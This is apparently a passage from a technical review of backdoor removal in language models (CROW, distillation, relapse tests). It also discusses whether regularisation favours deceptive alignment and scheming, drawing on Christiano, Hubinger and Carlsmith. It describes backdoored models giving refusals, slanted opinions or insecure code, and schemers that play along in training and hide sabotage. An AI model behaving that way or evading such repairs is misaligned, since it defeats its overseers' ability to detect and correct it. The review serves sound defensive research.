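| Flat-minimum fine-tuning | not tested | not tested | 2.5% | 92.1% |

Attention matching did much worse in the later tests. Against an attack that blends a faint second image into the picture, it reduced the attack success rate to 4.0% in the original paper but only to 55.0% in Zhu and colleagues' tests, which used a different network. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, also found that attention matching left a noticeable attack success rate and lowered accuracy. They reported better results from matching both the attention maps and the relations between maps from different layers. A method's results in its own paper may therefore be a poor predictor of how it will perform on someone else's backdoored models.

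The small rise in average accuracy after flat-minimum fine-tuning came from two of the ten attacked models. The attacks had left these two unusually inaccurate, at about 84.5%, and retraining repaired the damage. Average accuracy on the other eight fell from 92.9% to 92.4%.

Zhu and colleagues give some evidence that flat-minimum fine-tuning changes a network's internal representations as well as its outputs. When they plotted the representation of each image, images with the trigger still formed a separate cluster after ordinary fine-tuning, but were mixed in with the clean images after flat-minimum fine-tuning. However, such a plot reduces hundreds of dimensions to two, so it can hide differences that remain.

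### Consistency between the layers of a language model

For language models, *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024) proposed a constraint that needs only 100 clean examples. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. Min and colleagues found that these states usually change smoothly from one layer to the next, but that in a backdoored model, a trigger makes them change abruptly, mainly in the early and middle layers.

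Their penalty is the average, over all tokens t and layers l, of

1 − cos( H_t^(l), H_t^(l−1) ),

where H_t^(l) is the hidden state of token t at layer l. The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction, so the penalty is zero if no layer changes the direction at all. Because the defender has no triggered prompts, the method imitates their effect. It slightly alters the numbers that represent a clean text, in the direction that most increases the penalty, and then trains the model to reduce

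total loss = (language-modelling loss) + α × (penalty on the altered text).

Regularisation is meant to keep a small disturbance from growing as it passes through the layers. If each of 32 layers enlarged a disturbance by 10%, it would end up about 21 times as large, compared with about 1.4 times if each layer enlarged it by 1%. With growth limited in this way, a trigger that relies on it would lose most of its effect.

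Min and colleagues planted the backdoors with 500 poisoned examples in a training set of 52,000. The repair took less than four minutes on one high-end processor. The table gives averages over five attacks, except in the last row, which covers one attack. An AI judge scored helpfulness from 0 to 10.

| Model and hidden behaviour | Attack success before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After CROW | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after CROW |
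|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, slanted opinions | 33.2% | 10.2% | 0.5% | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Llama-2-13B, slanted opinions | 57.2% | 30.3% | 2.1% | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusals | 90.1% | 63.0% | 7.0% | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B, slanted opinions | 53.3% | 42.5% | 1.8% | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Mistral-7B, refusals | 85.3% | 78.4% | 1.7% | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| CodeLlama-13B, unwanted code | 73.0% | 9.9% | 3.0% | 3.2 | 4.5 |

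One of the five attacks was adapted from *Sleeper Agents*. In the Llama-2-13B model trained to refuse, ordinary fine-tuning cut the attack's success rate from 92.7% to 52.8%, and CROW cut it to zero. This is consistent with Hubinger's findings on the largest models, since 13 billion parameters is small by current standards and none of the models tested with CROW had learned to reason about deception.

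The gains in helpfulness in some rows are easy to misread, because planting the backdoor had made several models poor at ordinary questions and any training on good examples helped. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B's helpfulness score to 5.3 in the first setting, compared with 3.8 for CROW, so CROW's consistency penalty reduced the gain.

The defender also has to choose α. One attack on Llama-2-7B still succeeded 19.6% of the time with the original setting, and Min and colleagues reduced this to under 3% by raising α by one. They could do this because they knew the trigger and so could measure the attack success rate. A defender without the trigger would not know that the first attempt had failed. Choosing a very high α to be safe would make the model less useful. In a test on CodeLlama-7B, helpfulness fell from 3.95 to 3.23 when α rose from 5.5 to 11.

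Min and colleagues also tried the method on a weakness that nobody had planted. They used an automatic search to find prompts that made a clean Llama-2-7B comply with harmful requests. These prompts worked 63% of the time before retraining and 29% afterwards, even with α at 11. The constraint therefore has some effect beyond planted backdoors, but a much weaker one.

### When the defender has a clean model, the training set or the trigger

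Some methods need more than clean examples. The defence proposed by Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, needs a small clean model. The defender downloads an older language model such as BERT from its official source, trains it on clean examples of the task, and uses it as the teacher. The large suspect model is the student, and its objective is

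loss = α × (error on the true label) + β × KL(teacher ‖ student) + γ × ‖h_S − h_T‖²,

where h_S and h_T are the student's and teacher's final hidden states. An extra layer in the teacher makes the two states the same length.

The hidden-state term accounts for most of the reduction in attack success. Zhao and colleagues tested each part against a backdoor whose trigger was a sentence about watching a 3D film. Averaged over three models, attack success was 91% after training on the true labels alone. Adding only the KL term reduced it to 81%, adding only the hidden-state term reduced it to 15%, and adding both reduced it to 10%. This is probably because the suspect model already gives nearly the right answers on clean text, so it has to change little to copy a clean teacher's answers, whereas copying the teacher's hidden states forces it to process the text differently.

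This approach suits tasks that a small model can do well, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. A small clean teacher would be less useful for repairing a general assistant. Zhao and colleagues reduced attack success from 95.6% to 0.2% on text summarisation, but summarisation is still a single well-defined task.

*BeDKD* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) assumes instead that the defender has the poisoned training set and a few hundred clean examples of each class. The method first finds some of the poisoned examples by training a copy of the suspect model on clean examples with deliberately wrong labels, while keeping the copy's internal signals close to the original's. The copy forgets how to do the task but mostly keeps the backdoor, so it disagrees with the original on clean examples and agrees with it on examples that contain the trigger.

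The second stage distils the suspect model into another copy of itself. Both steps use the same loss,

L = λ × (error on the label) + (1 − λ) × (difference from the suspect model).

Training alternates between two steps. It lowers L on clean examples, so the student keeps its ordinary behaviour, and raises L on the examples identified as poisoned, which pushes the student away from both the attacker's label and the suspect model's response.

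The search for poisoned examples works best when many examples are poisoned. In the film-review tests, it missed about 21% of poisoned examples and wrongly flagged about 1.3% of clean ones. If 500 of 10,000 training examples were poisoned, it would flag about 390 poisoned examples and 120 clean ones. If only 100 were poisoned, which is close to the share in Min and colleagues' experiments, it would flag about 79 poisoned examples and 125 clean ones. Much of the second stage would then train the model away from good answers, unless the defender used a stricter threshold.

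*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* describes a method for a defender who has recovered the trigger. The paper studies models that start with a blank answer and fill in many words at once, instead of writing from left to right. To find the trigger, the defender hides each word of a suspicious prompt in turn. A word is probably the trigger if it is unlikely given the surrounding words and hiding it greatly changes the predicted answer.

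The defender then freezes a copy of the suspect model as the teacher. The teacher sees only a clean prompt x, while the student sees both x and the same prompt with the trigger inserted, x⁺. The objective is

loss = KL( teacher(x) ‖ student(x⁺) ) + β × KL( teacher(x) ‖ student(x) ),

added up over all positions in the answer. The first term teaches the student to ignore the trigger, and the second preserves its ordinary answers. This takes 512 clean prompts without answers and no clean model, because the suspect model behaves well when the trigger is absent.

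The table below gives average results for all three methods. In the first two rows, "before" means after ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, because Zhao and colleagues used that as their baseline.

| Method and task | Attack success before | Attack success after | Ordinary performance before | Ordinary performance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small clean teacher, film reviews | 69.4% | 10.4% | 96.1% | 95.8% |
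| Small clean teacher, news topics | 92.2% | 19.3% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| BeDKD, film reviews | 96.0% | 1.8% | 90.3% | 90.6% |
| BeDKD, offensive language | 97.8% | 1.3% | 80.6% | 82.0% |
| BeDKD, news topics | 99.2% | 0.8% | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Self-distillation with the trigger | 95% | 1% | 3.57 out of 5 | 3.56 out of 5 |

The averages for the small clean teacher hide some failures. On news topics, a backdoor triggered by a sentence structure still succeeded 46.8% of the time in one model. Wu and colleagues tested the same defence on a BERT model with other attacks. Those attacks succeeded 27.3% of the time on average on film reviews but only 3.3% on news topics, the opposite of the pattern in Zhao and colleagues' results.

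The two methods that train directly on triggered inputs have the lowest rates. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the result makes sense because triggered inputs let training target the behaviour that needs to change. Wu and colleagues' comparisons also support this. Ordinary distillation from the suspect model left an average attack success rate of 92.9% on film reviews, far higher than for the fresh students trained on clean text in the previous section. This is probably because their student starts as a copy of the suspect model, so training it to match the teacher's answers creates no pressure to remove the backdoor.

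Recovering a trigger is often the hardest part. The detector for masked diffusion models caught 99.3% of triggered prompts while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones, but the defender has to receive a triggered prompt first. The method also looks for particular words, and there may be none to find if the model misbehaves whenever it detects that its training has ended.

### Testing whether the behaviour comes back

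The attack success rates above all come from models tested immediately after repair, so they cannot show whether the repair removed the backdoor or only suppressed it.

A relapse test, like Lee and colleagues' relearning attack, trains the repaired model a little further. In one version, the tester uses a few triggered examples and sees how quickly the backdoor returns. In the other, the tester uses harmless data unrelated to the trigger. The second version is more relevant to a company whose customers will fine-tune the model, since they could restore the backdoor by accident.

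The first version needs a comparison with a model that never had the backdoor, because any model can learn one from a modest number of examples. If a repaired model returns to 90% attack success after ten triggered examples and a clean model needs 200 to reach the same rate, the repair left much of the backdoor in place. If both need about 200, the test has found no trace of the old backdoor.

A 2024 paper, *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested several existing repair methods by retraining the repaired models on a very small number of triggered examples. The models had low attack success rates after repair, but they quickly relearned their backdoors. The paper's explanation is that the repairs had not moved the weights far enough from those of the backdoored model.

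The proposed remedy adds training steps that push the weights further along this path, away from the backdoored model, while preserving ordinary accuracy. Models repaired this way resisted relearning much better. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that adding more noise to a model's old weights slowed the return of an unwanted capability.

A particular concern with the language-model repairs described here is how far they move the model from its old weights. CROW, the small clean teacher and the self-distillation method all used low-rank adaptation or similar techniques in their main tests. Anyone who removed the weights that such training adds would have the backdoored model again. A developer can merge the added weights into the original ones before releasing the model, but the repair is still a restricted change to the backdoored model. This is a good reason to test whether the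 backdoor returns after further training, though it does not prove that it would.

Masking may be enough for some purposes. A company that runs a repaired model on its own computers and never trains it again mainly needs the bad behaviour not to appear. It still needs to know that the behaviour is absent on the real trigger, not just on the prompts it tried. In *Sleeper Agents*, adversarial training suppressed the behaviour on the prompts used in training but not on the real trigger. A company that publishes the weights, or plans another round of reinforcement learning, has more reason to insist on removal. Further training cannot remove some backdoors, as Goldwasser and colleagues proved for their signature-based construction.

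### The limits of planted backdoors

Nearly all these tests used backdoors that the experimenters had planted, with triggers they knew. This is hard to avoid, because attack success rate can't be measured without a known trigger, but it affects the results in several ways.

Tuning a defence to each attack uses information that a real defender would lack. Li and colleagues set the weight β differently for each attack, and Min and colleagues adjusted α after seeing that an attack still worked. Performance with a single setting, chosen before anyone has seen the trigger, would be a better guide to what a defender can expect.

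The defences may also depend on side effects of how the backdoor was planted. Min and colleagues suspect that the abrupt changes between layers occur because the model has overfitted a small number of poisoned examples. Flat-minimum fine-tuning relies on the backdoor being concentrated in units with large weights. Hidden behaviour that a model picked up gradually, from millions of ordinary training examples, might have neither feature. Min and colleagues acknowledge that they tested CROW mainly on poisoned data with known triggers, and that an attacker who knew about the defence might be able to avoid large changes between layers.

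However, hiding a backdoor from a defence can make the backdoor less effective. In the masked diffusion defence's own evaluation, adapting the attack to evade the detector cut its success rate from 82% to 6%. This test covered only one model and one kind of backdoor, so other attackers might do better.

The behaviours in these tests are also unusually easy to recognise, because a fixed refusal or a line of code that prints a certain word is either present or absent. A coding assistant that occasionally leaves a subtle security hole would be harder to score, and a repair could reduce the obvious cases while leaving the subtle ones.

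Hubinger accepts a similar limitation in his own work. He calls deliberately misaligned models "model organisms", by analogy with laboratory mice that researchers infect with a disease to test treatments. He points out that results in mice often fail to carry over to humans, and that the same applies to results from these models. If a treatment fails on a planted backdoor, a developer has good reason to distrust it, but one that succeeds may still fail on behaviour that arose in some other way.

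*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) proposes a way to measure whether removing a known backdoor also weakens others in the same model. For each backdoor, the method records how the model's internal signals on text containing the backdoor's trigger change when training removes it. The method then checks whether removing a different backdoor changes the signals on the same text in a similar way. If the changes were often similar, a defender could plant a backdoor and remove it in the hope of weakening an unknown one. But the measurement requires removing both backdoors, so the defender could not use it to confirm that the unknown one was gone.

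## Whether regularisation disfavours hidden behaviour or selects for it

Regularisation works against hidden behaviour only if the hidden behaviour makes the model more complicated. A planted backdoor probably does, because the model has to recognise the trigger and respond to it. Deceptive alignment may not add any complexity, because a deceptive model could pursue its own aims with the same planning ability it uses for ordinary work. A penalty on complexity might then have no effect on the deception, or even favour it.

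### When a hidden mechanism pays for itself

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A developer trains a coding assistant with a complexity penalty of weight λ, and a share p of the training examples contain a trigger and a bad answer. A separate mechanism for the trigger adds Δ to the model's complexity and lowers the loss on each triggered example by L. The mechanism is worth having only if

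p × L > λ × Δ.

The table uses λ = 10⁻⁴ and L = 10 to compare a separate mechanism (Δ = 5) with one that mostly reuses skills the assistant needs anyway (Δ = 0.01).

| Share of triggered examples | Gain (p × L) | Cost if separate | Cost if mostly shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.000001 |

When one training example in 100,000 contains the trigger, the separate mechanism adds five times as much to the penalty as it takes off the training loss, so regularisation favours a model without it. At one in 1,000, the reduction in loss is 20 times the added penalty, and the mechanism remains. The two are equal at one in 20,000.

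The shared mechanism remains in both rows. The assistant already has to recognise phrases, and it can already recognise insecure code, so the backdoor only has to connect the two. The break-even point falls to one example in ten million.

The developer could raise λ to 10⁻², which would move the break-even point for the separate mechanism to one in 200. But this would also remove any useful skill that came up less often than that and had the same penalty and gain.

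If the trigger never appears in training, the mechanism behind the hidden behaviour does not reduce the training loss, so regularisation disfavours it if it makes the model more complex. But if the model with the hidden behaviour is simpler than the one without it, the penalty favours the hidden behaviour even though no training example rewards it. Disagreement about deceptive alignment is mainly about which of these models is simpler.

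This calculation compares finished models, and training may not reach the better one. Suppose a defender retrains a backdoored model on clean data, and weight decay shrinks every weight by one part in 100,000 at each step. If nothing in the data restores the weights that only the backdoor uses, they still have 99% of their original size after 1,000 steps and 37% after 100,000. A short repair can therefore leave a backdoor almost intact even when weight decay would eventually remove it.

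### Weight decay and memorised exceptions

There is some evidence that weight decay works against memorised exceptions. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) studies "grokking", in which a small network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, then gets the new ones right after much more training. The paper explains this as a competition between a circuit, or internal mechanism, that memorises examples and another that computes the general rule but takes longer to learn.

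Both circuits fit the training data, but one may be more efficient, giving equally confident answers with smaller weights. Once all the training answers are right, the ordinary loss still favours larger weights because they make the answers more confident, while weight decay favours smaller ones. The more efficient circuit produces more confidence for the same weight-decay penalty, so training strengthens it and weakens the other.

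The memorising circuit has to store each new example, so its regularisation penalty grows with the training set. The general rule already covers new examples, so its penalty stays the same. Memorising should therefore have the lower penalty until the training set reaches some critical size, after which the general rule should.

Varma and colleagues tested this on small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) that learned to add numbers modulo 113, a task with 12,769 possible questions. To measure how large the weights must be for memorising, they trained networks on random answers, which no rule could predict. As the number of examples grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, but networks that had learned the real rule did not.

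The researchers also took networks that had learned the rule and trained them further on a small part of the data. When that part was below the critical size, the networks went back to memorising, and their accuracy on new questions fell from 100% to nearly zero. The strength of the weight decay had almost no effect on the size at which this happened.

In the illustration, a higher λ removes more mechanisms. The strength of weight decay matters there because the mechanism handles examples that nothing else in the model handles. In the addition networks, both circuits handle the same examples, so weight decay of any strength favours the more efficient one. A deceptive model and an honest one would also fit the same training data, so if the comparison holds, stronger weight decay would not change which of them training favours.

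A backdoor with a fixed trigger is a small general rule, although it resembles a memorised exception in being useless on ordinary inputs. Storing 500 unrelated exceptions takes 500 separate pieces of information, but "refuse if this phrase appears" covers 500 poisoned examples as easily as 50. Weight decay should therefore work much better against scattered errors than against a backdoor with one trigger. Sumit and colleagues found that their Qwen students learned the backdoor much better from 150 triggered prompts than from 60, as one would expect if extra examples increase the benefit of learning the rule but not the weight-decay penalty. They did not vary the weight decay, so this is only indirect support.

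Varma and colleagues did not test backdoors. They acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete, because grokking can also occur without weight decay. They expect a realistic model to contain many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies, not two distinct kinds.

### Repeated self-distillation

Distillation can simplify a model even when the student has the same design as its teacher and trains on the same inputs. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) analyses what happens when this is repeated, with each student becoming the next teacher. The proof concerns fitting curves to numerical data, where each fit is the smoothest curve, or the simplest by some similar measure, that keeps the average squared error within a fixed tolerance.

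The fitted curve is a weighted sum of basic shapes. Each fit multiplies the weight of shape k by

d_k / (d_k + c),

where d_k is larger for shapes that the regulariser penalises less, and c is a positive number that depends on the tolerance and the current labels. If c is 0.1, a smooth shape with d = 1 keeps 91% of its weight at each fit, while a rougher shape with d = 0.1 keeps 50%. After four fits, they keep 68% and 6%. In reality c changes from one fit to the next, but the rougher shapes still fade faster.

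This suggests that under repeated self-distillation, a backdoor that adds a sharp spike to an otherwise smooth function should fade quickly, because it would consist largely of rough shapes. A backdoor that depends on a broad feature of the input would fade more slowly, along with the model's ordinary behaviour.

Mobahi and colleagues prove that too many rounds of distillation shrink the function until it is zero everywhere, which makes the model useless. In their example, with 11 noisy points from a sine curve, the fit improved at first, then became too flat, and collapsed after the fourth fit. They also ran more than ten rounds on image classifiers. Accuracy on the original training labels fell as the rounds went on, while accuracy on new images rose and then fell. Stopping a single model's training early, at the same training loss, did not have the same effect.

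None of these experiments involved a backdoor. The theory also describes real neural networks only approximately, and works best for very wide ones. If the training inputs include triggers, the theory does not imply that the teacher's bad answers will disappear before its useful ones.

### Why a regulariser might favour deception

The Alignment Research Center doubts that its own defence, distillation plus ensembling, would work against deceptive alignment. Besides its concern about the random trigger, it worries that many regularisers may favour deceptive alignment, because goal-directed strategies can be deeper and more general than other ways of doing well in training.

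A coding assistant could learn thousands of separate habits, such as closing files and checking user input, or it could learn a general ability to work out what a task requires and plan how to do it. If the tasks are varied enough, the planning ability may take less machinery than all the habits together. But a planner needs a goal, and planners with many different goals would write good code in training if they understood that this would help them later.

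Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the simplest honest model has a complexity of 500 and the simplest deceptive one 498. Then Δ is −2. If both models give identical answers throughout training, the deceptive model's total loss is lower by 0.0002 at λ = 10⁻⁴, and raising λ would widen the gap.

A fresh student might become deceptive for the same reason as its teacher, and a vote among many students would not help if most of them were deceptive. Christiano and colleagues see similar problems with other forms of regularisation but are more hopeful about sampling functions near the suspect one.

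The Center raises this as a worry and gives no proof or experiment to support it. The argument also depends on what the regulariser penalises. A model that plans deceptively may be short to describe but slow to run, so a penalty on computation might disfavour it even if a penalty on size does not.

### Whether the smallest circuit can be deceptive

In *Open question* (2018), Paul Christiano posed a precise version of this question by asking whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", a goal-directed process that solves the problem only because doing so serves some other aim. He suspected that it could not, because if a circuit computes the answer to "Should I predict well?", one could replace that computation with a fixed "yes". The new circuit would be smaller and could never decide to stop predicting well.

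This intuition is hard to prove. The natural approach is to give a procedure that takes any daemon and produces a smaller circuit that solves the same problem. But the daemon might be obfuscated so that no efficient procedure could find the part to remove. A smaller circuit might still exist, so obfuscation blocks this kind of proof but doesn't show that the intuition is false.

The intuition also covers only some kinds of hidden aims. A commenter pointed out that evolution didn't make people calculate how to have the most descendants, but gave them desires for tasty food and friends, which promoted survival and reproduction in the past. The smallest circuit might similarly pursue useful subgoals directly and keep pursuing them when they no longer help. Christiano accepted this point and distinguished "upstream" daemons, which pursue something that normally leads to good performance, from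 "downstream" daemons, which perform well as a means to something else. His argument applies only to downstream daemons, which include deceptively aligned models.

He thought upstream daemons were more likely, but easier to deal with because a developer can test the model in a broader range of situations. A downstream daemon would look for an opportunity to misbehave that the developer would not notice.

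Evan Hubinger proposed a counterexample in 2019, based on two assumptions:

- For some varied set of tasks, the smallest circuit that reaches a given average performance works by learning. For each task, it searches for a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) and then runs that policy.
- On at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.

The next step in the argument is to combine all the tasks into one large task, which starts by picking one of the original tasks at random. A circuit's average performance on the large task equals its average over the original set. The smallest circuit that performs well enough on the large task is therefore the same learning circuit, and it still runs a deceptive policy on at least one of the original tasks.

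Most of the dispute is about the proof's assumptions. Critics asked why the smallest circuit would learn a policy instead of having the right one built in. Hubinger replied that built-in policies take more space as the number of tasks grows, while a learning algorithm need not. For example, if each built-in policy takes 10,000 gates and a learning circuit takes a million, the learning circuit is smaller once there are more than 100 tasks. Some critics doubted that search is the most compact way to do the tasks that modern networks face. Many tasks also share shortcuts that a circuit could use without a general search.

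Even if both assumptions hold, the outer circuit need not have a hidden aim. It may be searching for the best policy, and the deception may arise only in the policy it finds. The developer penalised the size of the outer circuit, but the search inside the model does not have to penalise the size of the policies it considers. A regulariser that makes one level of learning safe may therefore do nothing to make learning inside the model safe.

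A later commenter on *Open question* found the counterexample reasonably convincing but suggested a possible way round it. If penalising computation did make a search safe without making it less effective, an evaluator who knew this would trust predictions from a safe inner search more than from an unsafe one. Training on the evaluator's judgements would encourage the model to use the safe method internally. The commenter did not know whether such a method exists or would work at both levels.

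### The simplicity and speed of scheming

Joe Carlsmith weighs related arguments about neural networks in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He defines a "schemer" as a model that tries to do well in training specifically to gain power for itself or other AIs later, which is a form of deceptive alignment.

According to the simplicity argument for expecting schemers, a model that wants almost anything in the long run might find it useful to do well in training and gain power later. Only a few goals, such as following instructions honestly or getting a high score, lead a model to do well in training without scheming. If training favours simple goals, it may therefore produce a schemer, because the far larger set of goals that could motivate scheming may include a simpler one.

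Carlsmith estimates that this advantage is tiny. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters (weights) uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters on average, so leaving honesty out of the model's goal would save at most about a millionth of its parameters.

The real saving is probably much smaller, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to imitate it. Once the model has the concept, it only needs some way to use that concept as a goal, which Carlsmith pictures as an address in a database. With 2⁵⁰ concepts, an address takes at most 50 bits on average, so a simpler goal might save about 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion. He warns that a real model may not store its goals this way.

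The speed argument, by contrast, suggests that penalising computation disfavours scheming, because a schemer has to do reasoning that an honest model doesn't. The schemer has to work out that doing well in training will serve its goal, and it must keep checking whether the time has come to act. If it also sabotages work while people are still watching, it has to hide the sabotage.

Carlsmith considers a model that performs up to 10,000 sequential steps per input and uses ten of them to decide to play along. Those ten steps are about 0.1% of its computation, while the simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of its parameters. The first percentage is a thousand times the second, but computation and parameters are different resources, and Carlsmith leaves open how to weigh one against the other. He tentatively concludes that scheming loses more in speed than it gains in simplicity.

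This estimate has several weaknesses. A model might do the extra reasoning in parallel with useful work, or store its decision instead of repeating the reasoning for every input. The extra reasoning might also require additional parameters, so a penalty on size would also disfavour scheming.

Carlsmith also thinks that either effect could be too small to matter. Training may not be precise enough to respond to a difference of 0.1%, and choices such as when to stop training could easily have a larger effect. He finds none of these arguments very forceful. He also doubts one prediction of a strong preference for simplicity, that a schemer would pursue the simplest possible long-term goal even if it were unrelated to training. Under that prediction, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up trying to maximise hydrogen if that were the simplest goal.

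### Which penalties discourage which behaviour

These arguments suggest that different penalties discourage different kinds of hidden behaviour:

| Penalty | Hidden behaviour it should discourage | Hidden behaviour it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A separate mechanism for a rare trigger, or many memorised exceptions | A hidden goal pursued with general planning ability |
| Computing time | Long reasoning about whether training is over | A quick reaction to a fixed phrase |
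| Distance from a trusted model's weights | A new mechanism that needs large changes | Behaviour that needs only a small change |
| Distance from a trusted model's outputs | New behaviour that appears on the prompts used for comparison | New behaviour on triggers that never appear there |

A penalty on size has its clearest effect when it leaves a model no capacity to memorise exceptions, as in Manoj and Blum's result on memorisation capacity. A large language model has plenty of spare capacity, some of which it needs to store rare facts.

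Computing time is harder to penalise. A standard network performs about the same calculations for each token whether or not it is planning, so ordinary training puts little direct pressure on speed. Carlsmith suggests limiting a model's computation, or making it plan in notes people can read. These measures could make the model less capable and would not necessarily remove behaviour it has already learned. In *Sleeper Agents*, the backdoor persisted after Hubinger and colleagues distilled away the written reasoning.

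The two kinds of distance treat rare triggers differently. A penalty on changes to the weights charges for a new mechanism once, however rarely the model uses it, so the first illustration still applies and a rare trigger may not be worth the cost. A penalty on changes to the outputs usually takes the form

total loss = training loss + β × KL(new model ‖ trusted model),

averaged over the training prompts. If triggers make up a share p of those prompts, the gain from learning the bad answer and the penalty for it are both proportional to p. Rarity therefore cancels out.

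For example, suppose the trusted model would give a one-word bad answer with a probability of one in 22,000, and the new model can treat triggered prompts separately. The new model then minimises its total loss on triggered prompts by giving the bad answer 85% of the time when β is 0.1, and 12% of the time when β is 1. These figures are the same whether the trigger appears in one prompt in a thousand or one in a million, though in practice training might take a very long time to learn the rarer trigger.

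If no prompt contains the trigger, the penalty on outputs cannot measure how the model behaves when triggered. The comparison model must also be trustworthy, because keeping a suspect model close to its own earlier weights or outputs would help preserve a backdoor it already had. By contrast, in the 2024 work on superficial backdoor removal, pushing the weights further from the backdoored model made the repair last longer.

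### What experiments have measured

The experiments with planted backdoors show that some constraints can reduce hidden behaviour, but they do not show what determines whether training produces an honest model or a deceptive one. CROW's consistency penalty, for example, may depend on abrupt changes between layers that might not occur in a model that became deceptive through ordinary training.

In Kitkana and Arora's 2026 experiment on subliminal learning, penalising early changes in the student's outputs only slightly reduced what it inherited from its teacher. This gives a little evidence about the effect of keeping a model close to its original. But the network was small and digit recognition was a harmless stand-in for an unwanted trait, so the result does not show how well a similar penalty would work against a backdoor in a language model.

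The evidence on deceptive alignment is even less direct. AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of the UK institute's research agenda, lists as an open problem which training methods and network designs most strongly favour helpful or deceptive behaviour. It also proposes looking for a measurable sign that a model trained by reinforcement learning is concealing its own goal, a question on which AISI knows of no earlier work. Replying to critics of the simplicity argument, Carlsmith similarly said that any active evidence that training disfavours schemers is worth arguing for directly.

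Researchers could test the first illustration by training many copies of a model with different penalties and different shares of triggered examples. If hidden behaviour adds a fixed amount to the penalty, strengthening the penalty should raise the share of triggered examples needed for the backdoor to survive. They could also compare an arbitrary trigger with one that uses a skill the model already needs, such as recognising the date. If strengthening the penalty raises the required share less for the second trigger, that would suggest that reusing an existing skill reduces the penalty the backdoor adds. The same test would be much harder for deceptive alignment, because researchers would need models that became deceptive without anyone training them to, and a reliable way to recognise them.
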